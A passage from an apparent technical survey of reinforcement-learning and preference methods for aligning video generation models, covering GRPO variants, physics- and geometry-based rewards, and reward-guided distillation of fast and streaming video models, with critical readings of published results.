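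They instead adopted the approach of *Flash-GRPO* (2026), which, like LongCat, uses a single random step per prompt. Different prompts get different steps, so a batch still covers many noise levels. Flash-GRPO also corrects the strength of each update, dividing by

$$\lambda(t)=\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\frac1{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t\,t}{2(1-t)}\right).$$

At $a=1$ this is the factor in LongCat's gradient, so the two projects make the same correction. Without it, Flash-GRPO's reward collapsed after 300 to 400 GPU-hours. An ordinary run averages over many steps of each clip, which evens out differences in strength between steps. With only one step per prompt, an update can be far too strong or too weak, which may also explain why MixGRPO collapsed.

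### Shared beginnings and credit for single steps

Ordinary GRPO assigns a clip's advantage to all its steps, though a clip may have a good composition and badly drawn hands. BranchGRPO locates the difference by letting clips share part of their path. The sampler starts from one latent, splits the path in two at chosen steps, and continues until it has a full group. If the four clips from the earlier example come from two forks, one early and one late, the scores separate like this:

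| Clip | Reward | GRPO advantage at every step | Early fork: branch average minus overall average | Late fork: reward minus branch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.18 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.39 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.57 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Clip C provides no training signal in ordinary GRPO, but the tree shows that its early steps were better than the alternative and its late steps were worse. TreeGRPO, a related method, compares neighbouring branches in this way, while BranchGRPO computes advantages separately at each depth of the tree.

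Sharing steps also saves computation. Generating 16 clips separately, at 20 steps each, takes 320 steps. If the clips start as one path and every path splits in two after steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, they take only 124. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey, reports that BranchGRPO achieves 16% better alignment than DanceGRPO with 55% less training time. However, the clips are less varied, because those that split late have nearly the same composition.

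DenseGRPO assigns credit to single steps without a tree. At any point on the path, the model can predict the clean result directly, as $\hat x_1=z_k+(1-t)\,u_\theta$. DenseGRPO scores this prediction before and after each step and uses the difference as that step's reward. The differences add up to the final score minus the score of the first prediction. On images, this modestly raised PickScore, a preference score, from 22.5 with Flow-GRPO to 23.1, and GenEval accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74. The method would take more compute for video, because an ordinary reward model needs every prediction decoded. Predictions from early steps are also blurred in ways that are rare in such a model's training data.

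### Using old clips again

GRPO discards its clips after each round, including rare successes. If all four clips for a hard prompt score 0, their advantages are also 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the best earlier clip for a prompt and substitutes it for one of the new clips. If the old clip scored 1 and the three new ones score 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58, so training can push the model toward the successful clip. The method can't help with prompts on which the model has never succeeded.

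An old clip comes from an earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, which would not have produced it with the same probability as the current one. Replacing $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with $\pi_{\text{off}}$ in the ratio $\rho$ corrects for this, but the ratio then often falls outside the clipping range, and more than 40% of the old samples went to waste. OP-GRPO leaves $\rho$ alone and multiplies the whole clip's contribution by

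$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_{k+1}\mid z_k,c)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(z_{k+1}\mid z_k,c)} ,$$

which reduced the waste to 11.8%. The last denoising steps need separate treatment. They add so little noise that a tiny change in the model makes an old move look almost impossible, so OP-GRPO lets the current model generate the end of the path again.

On three image tasks and one video task, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final result with 34.2% of the training steps on average. On the video task, rendering lettering with the smallest Wan 2.1 model, it needed 30.1% of Flow-GRPO's training time. The reward came from a rule-based text check, which suits the method because successes are rare at first and easy to recognise. Preference scores vary more smoothly, so reusing old clips may help less with them. Raising the share of old clips to 25% sped up learning but made training less stable.

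### Training on noised copies of finished clips

All the methods so far learn from the random steps that led to a clip. DiffusionNFT (2025) uses only the finished clip, adding fresh noise to it, as pretraining does, and training on the result. The system therefore doesn't have to store the steps, and it can generate clips with any sampler, including a fast deterministic one.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, a paper from August, reduce this approach to its simplest form. Their method, RVM, generates a clip $x_1$, gives it a weight $q$ based on its reward, and minimises

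$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[q\,\big\|u_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2+\beta(q)\,\big\|u_\theta(x_t,t,c)-u_{\text{anc}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary pretraining loss multiplied by a weight, much as in GigaVideo-1. But here the clips come from the model being trained, and a poor clip can have a negative weight, which pushes the model away from it. The second term keeps the model close to an anchor, such as the reference model.

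DiffusionNFT is a special case. It uses a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and two velocities on opposite sides of the anchor, $u^{\pm}=u_{\text{anc}}\pm b\,(u_\theta-u_{\text{anc}})$. Its loss is

$$\frac1{2b}\Big[r\,\|u^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|u^--v\|^2\Big],\qquad v=x_1-x_0 .$$

With $d=u_\theta-u_{\text{anc}}$ and $e=v-u_{\text{anc}}$, the squares expand to $\tfrac b2\|d\|^2-(2r-1)\,d\cdot e$ and the RVM loss expands to $\tfrac{q+\beta}2\|d\|^2-q\,d\cdot e$, up to additive constants. The two agree when $q=2r-1$ and $\beta=b-q$. A clip with a reward of 0.5 then has $q=0$, so it pulls $u_\theta$ neither toward $v$ nor away from it.

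The anchor is important in theory because, without it, the model can keep lowering the loss by increasing its error on clips with negative weights. A similar problem damaged videos in DPO. Choi and colleagues still trained their main video models without an anchor, so only the size and number of updates limited the drift.

Their results for the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 include RAM, a related method from control theory:

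| Model | Dynamic degree | VBench score for prompt match | VBench Total Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, without guidance | 54.17 | 65.73 | 76.02 |
| Pretrained, with guidance | 65.28 | 80.64 | 83.10 |
| Flow-GRPO | 55.56 | 64.87 | 75.91 |
| DanceGRPO | 58.33 | 66.06 | 79.46 |
| DiffusionNFT | 63.89 | 77.28 | 82.95 |
| RAM | 61.11 | 76.33 | 81.95 |
| RVM | 75.00 | 76.28 | 84.13 |

RVM generates videos without guidance, and its total score is eight points higher than the pretrained model's without guidance. Most of this gain only makes up for the missing guidance, since the pretrained model with guidance scores within about a point of RVM. Generating without guidance halves the number of passes per clip, but RVM scores four points lower than the guided pretrained model on matching the prompt.

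RVM's lead over DanceGRPO comes mainly from its reward, which included a term for optical flow. VBench also uses optical flow to measure dynamic degree. When Choi and colleagues left this term out, RVM's total was 80.39, less than a point above DanceGRPO's, and its dynamic degree was only 5.56. The DanceGRPO figures also come from another paper with different settings. On SkyReels, DiffusionNFT, RAM and RVM were all trained with the same rewards, and their totals were 86.16, 86.61 and 86.27. The exact form of the velocity loss therefore seems to matter less for the total than the choice of reward.

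### What a training run costs

Generating the clips takes a large part of the compute. A round with 32 prompts and 16 clips per prompt requires 512 clips, which at 50 steps with guidance means 51,200 passes through the network before the model is updated. Choi and colleagues estimate about 6,171 GPU-hours for a DanceGRPO run of 220 such rounds on the small Wan model, and about 525 for their own run of 90 rounds.

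This 11.8-fold difference has two causes. A round of 256 clips takes 14.5 GPU-hours with DanceGRPO, 13.5 with Flow-GRPO and 5.8 with RVM, mainly because RVM samples without guidance and updates at fewer noise levels. That accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the rest comes from RVM using about a fifth as many clips in total. The runs ended at different levels of quality, so the estimates do not show how long each method would take to reach the same quality.

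Training at low resolution also saves money. *TAGRPO* (2026), a variant for animating images, trained Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 only on 320p clips. Its models scored higher than DanceGRPO's on the project's own test at both 320p and 720p.

Better scheduling can save time without changing the learning method. *StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate long videos piece by piece, with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Scoring and training took up 63% to 75% of each round. The usual software generates all the clips before scoring any, and scores them all before training. Moving the scoring to separate GPUs made rounds 20% to 29% slower, because those GPUs sat idle 64% of the time and the remaining GPUs had more work to do.

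StageBreaker begins training before the scores arrive. The gradient for a clip is its advantage multiplied by a part that does not depend on the reward, so the system can compute that part early. Clipping works differently for positive and negative advantages, so StageBreaker keeps both versions of that part and uses the right one once the score is known. It also runs the model through each stored path once, instead of twice as in existing systems, and moves some work to idle GPUs. Training rounds ran up to 1.41 times as fast as with the usual schedule and up to 1.81 times as fast as with separate scoring GPUs. The resulting gradient is identical, so the speed-up does not affect quality.

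### Value estimates return

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VaRL*, a November paper from ByteDance and several universities, argue that group methods waste samples because they reduce each clip to one number. They return to differentiating the reward, but reach the early steps in a new way, with a student network that learns to predict the finished latent from any point on the current model's path. The model in training takes one step, the student predicts the finished latent from there, and the reward's gradient passes back through only the prediction and that one step. The student keeps learning from complete paths of the latest model, so its predictions stay close to what that model would produce.

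The predicted clip's score also serves the same purpose as the value network that GRPO removed. In a test, a conventional value network's predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the final reward, while the student's explained about 50% at the start and more with training.

On a 14-billion-parameter Wan model, people preferred VaRL's clips to the pretrained model's by a net 44.33% for aesthetics and 33.33% for motion. VaRL also beat a baseline that backpropagates through one-step predictions. These results support using the student network but do not show that VaRL needs fewer samples than GRPO on video. VaRL requires a reward with a gradient, which rules out rewards like the text check that OP-GRPO used.

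## From 2025: rewards computed from physics and geometry

Some errors in generated video break rules that developers can write down, so rewards can be computed without human judgements. A dropped ball should speed up steadily, a wall should keep its shape as the camera passes, and the camera should turn left when the user asks it to. From 2025, researchers estimated object motion, scene geometry and camera movement from generated clips, and based rewards on how far these departed from the rules.

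Papers often call these rewards verifiable, a term from language model training, where a program can check a mathematical answer exactly. For video, the rule may be exact, but other neural networks have to estimate the speeds, depths or camera positions it uses. A clip may also obey a rule because nothing happens in it, which is a serious flaw in a reward for models that already produce too little motion.

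### Constant acceleration

Le, Zhu and colleagues (*What about gravity in video generation?*, 2025) designed the reward NewtonRewards for five motions: free fall, horizontal and angled throws, and sliding down or up a ramp. The forces in each motion are constant, so the acceleration is too. They first fine-tuned the open model Open-Sora 1.2 on 50,000 simulated clips of these motions, with text and the first four frames as input.

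For each generated clip, a frozen network then estimates the optical flow $\phi_t$ between frames $t$ and $t+1$, which stands in for velocity. Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount from one frame to the next, so

$$\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}=0 .$$

The penalty is the squared size of the left-hand side. A ball that moves 3, 5 and 7 pixels in successive frames has a penalty of zero. If it moves 3, 5 and 5 pixels instead, the left-hand side is −2 and the penalty is 4.

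A second penalty uses V-JEPA 2, a successor to the network in VADER's rewards, to compare the visual features of the generated clip with those of the simulated clip of the same event. Le and colleagues treat these features as a stand-in for mass. This description is loose, because mass cancels out of the equations for all five motions. On a ramp, for example, the acceleration is $g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the ramp's angle and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. In practice, the penalty keeps the object in the picture and preserves its appearance.

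Both penalties are differentiable. The table compares the generated object with the simulated one after training on each penalty:

| Training | Position error | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.1098 | 0.1103 | 0.2792 | 3.3244 |
| Constant acceleration only | 0.1055 | 0.1165 | 0.2737 | 2.5348 |
| Feature matching only | 0.1109 | 0.1145 | 0.2793 | 3.3321 |
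| Both | 0.0962 | 0.1266 | 0.2628 | 3.0432 |

With both penalties, these four measures and a fifth, for shape, improved by 9.75% on average. An older reward, which only compares the optical flow with the simulation's, improved them by 7.61%, so most of the gain may not depend on writing the law into the reward. NewtonRewards still improved results by an average of 8.60% on higher or faster throws and steeper ramps than in training. But its acceleration error there was 5.16, well above the 3.32 that SFT alone achieved on settings within the training range.

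The version trained with the acceleration penalty alone had the lowest acceleration error in the table, but it failed because objects began to vanish. An empty scene has no flow and therefore no penalty. The formula makes this failure likely because, as printed, it compares the flow at the same pixels in three successive frames, although a moving ball covers different pixels each time. A pixel that the ball crosses might have flows of 0, 5 and 0, which leaves a remainder of −10 even when the motion is correct. Against a still background, only a scene without motion gets a penalty of exactly zero.

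Any constant acceleration also satisfies the formula, even an upward one, so only the simulated clips supply the strength and direction of gravity. The formula assumes a fixed camera and no collisions. An object dropped from the 0.5 to 1.5 metres used in training lands within 0.55 seconds, which is early in a two-second clip at normal speed, and the formula counts a correct landing as an error.

### A scene that keeps its shape

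*VIGOR* (Yin, Shi et al., 2026) rewards consistent three-dimensional geometry. The VGGT network estimates the depth of each frame and the position of the camera. The system picks points in the parts of a frame that have clear structure, calculates where each point lies in space, and projects it into the other frames to get a position $\hat p$. A tracker finds the position $p$ where the point actually appears. The error is the average of $\|\hat p-p\|$ over all points and pairs of frames.

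This calculation assumes that nothing in the scene moves except the camera. A person walking realistically therefore produces errors, while a frozen clip produces almost none. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the reward "inherently favors static frames". When they fine-tuned the smallest Wan 2.1 model on the highest-scoring clips, a separate measure of geometric error fell from 2.83 to 2.34, but dynamic degree, a measure of motion, also fell, from 27.3 to 15.6.

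A further stage of DPO on the best and worst clips lowered the geometric error to 2.13 and brought dynamic degree back to 25.8. This stage included an extra loss penalizing static output, which the paper credits with preventing a collapse in motion. But in the ablation, that loss added only 0.8 points of dynamic degree at the chosen strength, so most of the recovery must have come from something else. The source was probably the comparison with worse clips, which also preserved motion in Du and colleagues' experiments.

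### Comparing with a known answer

A frozen clip cannot pass a test that requires a particular movement. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used such a test to train CamVerse, a model that follows a camera path chosen by the user. A 3D reconstruction network estimates the camera's path in the generated clip and in a reference clip. Video does not reveal absolute size (a model village filmed from close up can look like a real one), so the system rescales and aligns the two paths before comparing them.

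It then cuts both paths into short segments and compares the movement within each. With $e_t$ for the error in position and $e_R$ for the angle between the two rotations, a segment's reward is

$$-(\lambda_t e_t+\lambda_R e_R).$$

If the camera turns 5 degrees too far at the start and then moves correctly, its absolute direction stays wrong throughout, but only one segment loses reward. On 100 test clips, GRPO with segment rewards reduced the rotation error from 0.444 to 0.329, compared with 0.374 for a single reward per clip.

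In the main text-to-video test, the position error fell by 25.8% and the rotation error by 21.0%. An image-quality score rose in that test but fell slightly, from 5.02 to 4.87, when the model animated a photograph. The evaluation also used a reconstruction network to estimate the camera path, so it could miss errors that such networks share. The reward requires only the camera to move, so a video that moves smoothly past motionless people could receive the maximum score.

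*Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) post-trains models that generate Minecraft footage from a player's key presses and mouse movements. Its method, RLIR, uses a network trained on 2,000 hours of gameplay to infer the actions from the generated frames. The reward is the share of inferred actions that match the player's.

Agreement between the two, measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.70 to 0.81 for a 700-million-parameter model. Real gameplay scores only 0.87 because the action estimator makes mistakes. The same estimator produced both the reward and this score, but a separate measure of distance from real footage also improved, falling from 231 to 207. Training with VideoReward raised the F1 score only to 0.73. A reward for matching the real frames pixel by pixel raised it to 0.71, and the model learned to darken its videos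 because some training footage was dark. Ye and colleagues had to remove static scenes from the training data because their estimator can't infer actions from them.

*PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the path of a rigid object in a generated video with its path in a real one. The paper adapts the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 to continue a clip from its first five frames. A segmentation network marks the object in each later frame, and the reward is minus the average distance between the object's centre in the generated video and its centre in the real one. The method assumes that the opening frames determine what happens next. This is reasonable for a rolling ball whose speed is visible, but most prompts have no single correct outcome.

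With this reward alone, the model favoured simple straight motion and avoided collisions, so the team gave frames at a collision three times the usual weight and neighbouring frames twice. This reduced the average distance only slightly, from 15.41 with equal weights to 15.03, so the evidence for the improvement is mainly visual. When all attempts at a clip are poor, training also includes the ordinary flow-matching loss on the real video.

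| Training | Average distance from real path | Overlap with real object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162.78 | 0.15 |
| SFT | 46.27 | 0.38 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0.61 |
| SFT, then both losses | 15.03 | 0.64 |

The pretrained model received one image, which doesn't show speed, so the extra frames may account for much of the first improvement. The gain from reinforcement learning is more convincing, though the test set has only about 50 videos.

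Larger systems also use rewards of this general kind. *CausalWM* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that predicts video for robots. The model first predicts optical flow and geometry, then the video. The last of its three training stages is reinforcement learning with several rewards computed from the predicted video. It ranked first on the benchmark TriWorldBench in September 2026, a result that reflects all three stages.

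### Learning physics without measuring it

Other projects try to improve physics without calculating whether a clip obeys a law. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, assume that real footage shows correct physics. Their method, PhysHPO, is a form of DPO with 21,000 real videos as winners, which language models selected mainly from captions. It makes comparisons at four levels:

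- **Whole clip:** the real video against the model's own version and against a clip made from an incomplete prompt.
- **State:** the real video against a copy with its first and last two frames replaced.
- **Motion:** structural information such as optical flow from the real video against that from the generated one.
- **Meaning:** the real video with its own caption against the same video with a caption altered to fit the generated clip.

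The method raised scores on *VideoPhy*. The figures below are the percentage of clips that both match the prompt and look physically correct:

| Training | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary DPO on the same real videos | 19.2 | 41.3 |
| PhysHPO | 25.9 | 45.9 |

For the larger model, whole-clip comparisons alone gave a score of 41.9. Adding the state level raised it to 43.6, the motion level to 45.1 and the meaning level to 45.9.

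*PhysMaster* (2025) adds a separate encoder that extracts physical information from the starting image. After SFT, it applies DPO first to the generator and then to the encoder. People chose the better video in each pair, so the training signal is human preference, not a physical measurement.

*VideoREPA* (2025) aligns the generator implicitly, by fine-tuning it so that the relations among its internal features match those in a frozen video-understanding network. For example, if that network represents two patches as parts of one moving object, the generator learns to relate them in a similar way. Because the method uses no reward, the generator has none to exploit, but it also isn't corrected when a clip it generates breaks a physical law.

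Published VideoPhy scores for physical correctness are near 40% for both VideoREPA and PhysMaster, but a fair ranking of methods would need the same base model, inputs and judge. In the PhysHPO table, replacing the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX with the 5-billion-parameter version adds 21 points before any physics training, about three times the largest gain from a training method. VideoREPA generates from text, whereas PhysMaster also receives an image. *VideoPhy* (2024) offers both human ratings and an automatic judge, which can give different scores. The PhysHPO figures aren't comparable with those for VideoREPA or PhysMaster because they also require the video to match the prompt.

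### Selecting clips with a predictive model

Methods that leave the generator unchanged are easier to compare, because they can all choose from the same clips. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called WMReward. V-JEPA 2, a latent world model, uses the first part of a window of frames to predict the features of the rest. The reward is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual features, averaged over all windows. This reward is based on the assumption that physically plausible events are easier to predict.

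The reward can steer sampling through its gradient, as in Flow-NRG, or select the best of several finished clips. Yuan and colleagues tested both on Physics-IQ with its original scoring, giving each generator a starting image and a prompt:

| Generator | Ordinary sampling | Steering | Best of 16 | Steering and best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.76 | 27.88 | 32.90 | 33.44 |
| MAGI-1 | 29.77 | 29.77 | 36.56 | 36.28 |
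| Wan 2.2 | 38.26 | – | 44.39 | – |
| Sora 2 | 42.30 | – | 46.43 | – |

Nearly all of the gain came from selection, and steering alone had almost no effect. The user must therefore generate 16 clips for every clip kept, whereas training is done only once. Selection also depends on a suitable scorer. Using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL to select among MAGI-1's clips lowered the score to 24.99.

But a clip can be predictable because its content is simple. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, a November paper, show cases in which WMReward rejects the more plausible clip, such as one of a cup that gives way under a load. SPAR repeats the clip's first and middle frames to make two static clips, then measures V-JEPA 2's prediction error on these as well. Its basic reward is

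$$R=E_{\text{static}}-E_{\text{clip}} ,$$

so a simple-looking scene loses its advantage. A completely frozen clip is identical to its static copies and scores exactly zero, as it also does under the full reward, which adds terms for local errors and changes over time. Freezing could therefore still pay whenever the moving alternatives score below zero.

The team let each method choose from the same three clips per prompt, all from the generator MiniMax-H3:

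| Selection | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.59 | 62.08 | 59.81 |
| WMReward | 42.88 | 61.88 | 61.11 |
| SPAR | 44.47 | 65.00 | 62.78 |

SPAR leads on all three tests, although its lead over WMReward on VideoPhy-2 Hard is three clips out of 180. The last column counts clips that score at least 4 out of 5 for both prompt match and physics. *VideoPhy-2* (2025) rates physics independently of the prompt, so a clip can pass on physics without matching the prompt. The 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 model reached the physics threshold in 73% of its clips but met both requirements in only 27%.

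## From 2025: aligning fast and streaming video models

Best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning both need a lot of compute, because each clip takes about a hundred passes through the network. Distillation reduces the compute by training a student model that needs only a few steps. The students in *FewStepRL* take four steps without guidance, so each clip takes four passes. Some students also generate frames in order, so a viewer can watch the beginning of a video while the model is still generating the rest.

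### Matching the teacher's distribution

Many of these students learn by distribution matching distillation (DMD), a method from image generation. DMD doesn't require the student to reproduce the teacher's clip for each starting noise. The student's clips only need to have the same distribution as the teacher's, and training reduces the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$ between the student's distribution $p_S$ and the teacher's $p_T$. Before comparing the two, DMD adds the same amount of noise to both. If an update moves each noisy student clip $x$ by a small amount $\delta(x)$, the divergence changes by

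$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_S}\big[(\nabla\log p_S(x)-\nabla\log p_T(x))\cdot\delta(x)\big],$$

so it falls fastest when every clip moves along $\nabla\log p_T-\nabla\log p_S$. Each of these gradients is called a score, in a different sense from a reward score. A flow-matching model gives an estimate of it, and the difference is

$$\nabla\log p_T(x_t)-\nabla\log p_S(x_t)=\frac{t}{1-t}\,\big[u_T(x_t,t,c)-u_S(x_t,t,c)\big].$$

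Here $u_T$ is the frozen teacher and $u_S$ is an auxiliary network. The auxiliary network keeps training on the student's latest clips with the ordinary flow-matching loss, so that it follows the student's changing distribution. To update the student, the system backpropagates the difference between $u_T$ and $u_S$ through the generated clip into the student's weights.

A one-dimensional example shows why DMD needs both scores. Suppose the teacher's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, while the student's have mean 0 and variance 0.25. The scores are $-x$ and $-4x$, and their difference, $3x$, pushes the student's outputs apart until the variances match. The teacher's score alone would pull them all towards 0.

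The divergence averages over the student's clips, so missing a rare kind of clip raises it only slightly. If 80% of the teacher's clips are nearly still and 20% are lively, as in the earlier example, a student that makes only still clips has a divergence of $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. A student that makes only lively clips has a divergence of 1.61 nats. A student too small to copy everything can therefore keep its divergence low by dropping the lively clips.

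DMD is still implicit alignment, because the update is zero once the two velocities agree, whether the clip shows a normal hand or a malformed one. If a tenth of the teacher's clips contain a distorted limb, so will a tenth of the clips from a student that matches the teacher perfectly.

### Generating frames in order

*From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced CausVid, which uses DMD to turn an ordinary video model into one that streams. The teacher attends to all frames at once and takes 219 seconds to generate 128 frames. The student generates the video in chunks, and each chunk attends only to itself and earlier chunks. A cache stores what the attention layers computed for those earlier chunks. The first frames take 1.3 seconds and the rest follow at about 9.4 per second, so 128 frames take about 15 seconds.

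A student of this kind makes each chunk from its own earlier chunks, errors included. CausVid trains on real earlier chunks with random amounts of noise added, so the student isn't trained on the flaws it will produce itself. Because errors carry over from chunk to chunk, a small change in how the model handles flawed input matters a lot in long videos. In an invented example, if each new chunk adds an error of 1 and carries over 1.2 times the previous chunk's error, the error is about 13 after 7 chunks and over 7,000 after 40. If each chunk carries over only 0.8 times the previous chunk's error, the error never exceeds 5.

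Self Forcing (2025) generates the earlier chunks with the student during training, then applies DMD to the resulting video. If errors grow, the student's videos become unlike the teacher's, so the loss trains the student to correct them. Lu, Zuo and Deng (2026) point out in *RAVEN* that Self Forcing treats the cached history as fixed, so the loss on later chunks can't improve how the model represents earlier ones. RAVEN places the student's finished chunks and its noisy ones in a single sequence, so gradients from later chunks can reach that representation.

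Lu and colleagues trained students that differed in how they used history. A vision-language model rated the amount of motion.

| History during training | VBench Total Score | Motion rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real chunks | 82.64 | 3.000 |
| Real chunks with noise, as in CausVid | 84.09 | 2.743 |
| The student's own chunks, as in Self Forcing | 84.06 | 2.347 |
| The student's own chunks, with gradients, as in RAVEN | 85.15 | 2.951 |

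Training on the student's own chunks scored higher than training on clean real ones, but no higher than training on noisy real ones, and it produced the least motion. The clips were short, which left errors little time to build up, so the table's results may not hold for long videos. RAVEN's lead also depends on giving later chunks more weight in the loss, as all four versions did. With equal weights, RAVEN scored only 83.82. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring still occur even when the student trains on its own chunks.

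### Adding rewards and preferences to distillation

DMD's divergence has the same form as the KL penalty in the explicit objective, with the teacher as the reference model. Adding a reward $r$ therefore turns distillation into explicit alignment. If the divergence is measured on clean clips, the ideal student samples from the teacher's distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

DOLLAR trains student models that generate video in a few steps. It combines distribution matching, consistency distillation (which trains a model to jump to the end of the denoising path) and optimisation of a latent reward. According to Li and colleagues, the combination is meant to prevent the loss of variety and detail seen in few-step models. *T2V-Turbo* had already added rewards to consistency distillation, but it scored decoded clips rather than latents.

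V.I.P. (2025) adds preference pairs to distillation. Its students have fewer parameters than their teachers and can't copy them completely. A DPO loss focuses the student on the qualities it most needs to recover, while an SFT loss maintains its general performance.

Reward Forcing (2025) gives clips with high rewards more weight in the distillation loss. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Astrolabe* that this method doesn't penalise poor clips or search for better ones. Reinforcement learning does both, but it needs clips that differ from one another.

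### Where streaming models get varied samples

Flow-GRPO varies its samples by adding noise to an otherwise deterministic sampler. That works less well for a student with only four large steps, because training then uses a different sampler from the one users get. Three projects from 2026 vary their samples in other ways.

Astrolabe generates the video's history once, freezes it, and then makes 24 versions of the next chunk from independent noise. It uses the DiffusionNFT loss and passes gradients only through the current chunk. This approach took 54.3 GB of memory, compared with 96.4 GB when the system generated each candidate as a separate full video.

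Astrolabe's rewards cover visual quality, motion and prompt match. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded visual quality alone, the model collapsed into static frames. They also penalise distance from the reference model, but only for clips that the main reward ranks much higher than the other rewards do. The evidence for this selective penalty is weak, because the results without any penalty are identical to those without the prompt-match reward, which suggests a copying error.

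Training Self Forcing's model with Astrolabe raised its visual-quality reward from 9.36 to 10.72, but its VBench Total Score only from 83.74 to 83.79. The training also did little to reduce the decline in prompt matching over time. In one-minute videos with a new prompt every ten seconds, the original model's score for matching the current prompt fell from 26.24 in the first ten seconds to 21.07 in the last ten. After training, it fell from 26.42 to 21.50.

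RAVEN uses randomness that its sampler already has. At each step, the student predicts the finished latent $\hat x_\theta$, then adds fresh noise to return to an intermediate level $s$:

$$z_s=s\,\hat x_\theta+(1-s)\,\epsilon .$$

The next latent is therefore Gaussian, with mean $s\,\hat x_\theta$ and standard deviation $1-s$. GRPO can use the latent's probability directly, except at the last step, which adds no noise. Training raised RAVEN's VBench total from 85.15 to 85.46, while versions with Flow-GRPO's type of noise scored between 85.03 and 85.27. The result is weak evidence of better quality in general, because the margin is small and four of the five rewards were quality and motion measures from VBench.

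*KVPO* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2026) starts all eight candidates from the same noise and varies which earlier frames are in the model's cache. For a stretch of five chunks, each candidate's cache keeps the three earliest and three latest frames and fills six other places with frames drawn at random from the rest of the history. The aim is to vary what happens in the video, since different noise mostly changes details of appearance.

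At deployment the model will have its normal history, so KVPO restores that history before calculating probabilities. It runs the current model on each candidate's intermediate latents and measures the squared difference $E_g$ between the new velocities and those that produced the candidate. Candidate $g$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{-E_g/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences count. GRPO uses these probabilities. If no candidate scores above the video made with the normal history, KVPO skips the update.

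Zhang, Cong and colleagues compared KVPO with Astrolabe on LongLive, a streaming model trained the same way as Self Forcing. The visual and motion rewards were part of training, but VBench quality was not.

| Training | Visual reward, short | VBench quality, short | Visual reward, long | Motion reward, long | VBench quality, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 81.89 | 6.34 | 1.41 | 78.42 |
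| Astrolabe | 9.98 | 81.41 | 7.26 | 1.44 | 78.46 |
| KVPO | 10.21 | 81.44 | 8.14 | 1.50 | 79.31 |

KVPO did better than Astrolabe on every measure here, most clearly on long videos, where a study with 32 participants also favoured it. On short videos, both methods lowered VBench quality, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvements across all metrics. The same model gained 2.15 points in Astrolabe's own evaluation, so Astrolabe's effect on quality the rewards don't measure depends heavily on the test setup.

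KVPO's results also depend on how much of the history it changes. When it randomized three places instead of six, the visual reward on long videos was 6.22, slightly below the untrained model's 6.34. When it randomized all nine, including those for the latest frames, the reward was 6.97.

### Seven methods on the same student

Astrolabe, RAVEN and KVPO differ in their rewards, models and tests as well as in their learning methods. *FewStepRL*, a November 2026 paper, instead compares seven learning methods in one codebase, first on images and then on video. Its students generate whole clips and do not stream. The comparison had to solve a problem that affects any few-step student of this type: the student predicts an average velocity over a long interval from $t$ to $s$, whereas most reinforcement learning losses need the velocity at a single moment. Writing $\bar u$ for the average, the two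 are related by

$$u=\bar u-(s-t)\,\frac{d\bar u}{dt}.$$

Methods with "MeanFlow" in their names estimate the correction from the student itself, and those with "DMD" use an auxiliary network like the one in distillation. On images, using the average velocity in DiffusionNFT without correction lowered the training reward from 1.450 to 1.440, while MeanFlowNFT raised it to 1.509.

Five of the seven methods compare scores within a group of outputs. Of these, FewStepGRPO is a version of GRPO, the two AWM methods weight the flow-matching loss by each output's advantage, and the two NFT methods adapt DiffusionNFT. The remaining two methods, ReFL and FewStepOPSD, use the reward's gradient.

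The gradient methods did best on images when the reward was the sum of three preference and prompt-match scores. They raised this sum from 1.450 to 1.623 and 1.641, while the group methods reached between 1.461 and 1.519. The gradient methods also scored higher on GenEval2, which was not part of the reward, with 0.452 and 0.463 against at most 0.412 for the group methods.

The video experiments used the smallest Wan 2.1 model, distilled to four steps, and 81-frame clips. Each method was trained for 250 rounds. The reward summed two frame-quality scores and VideoReward's scores for motion and prompt match. VBench scores were then measured on 4,730 clips per method.

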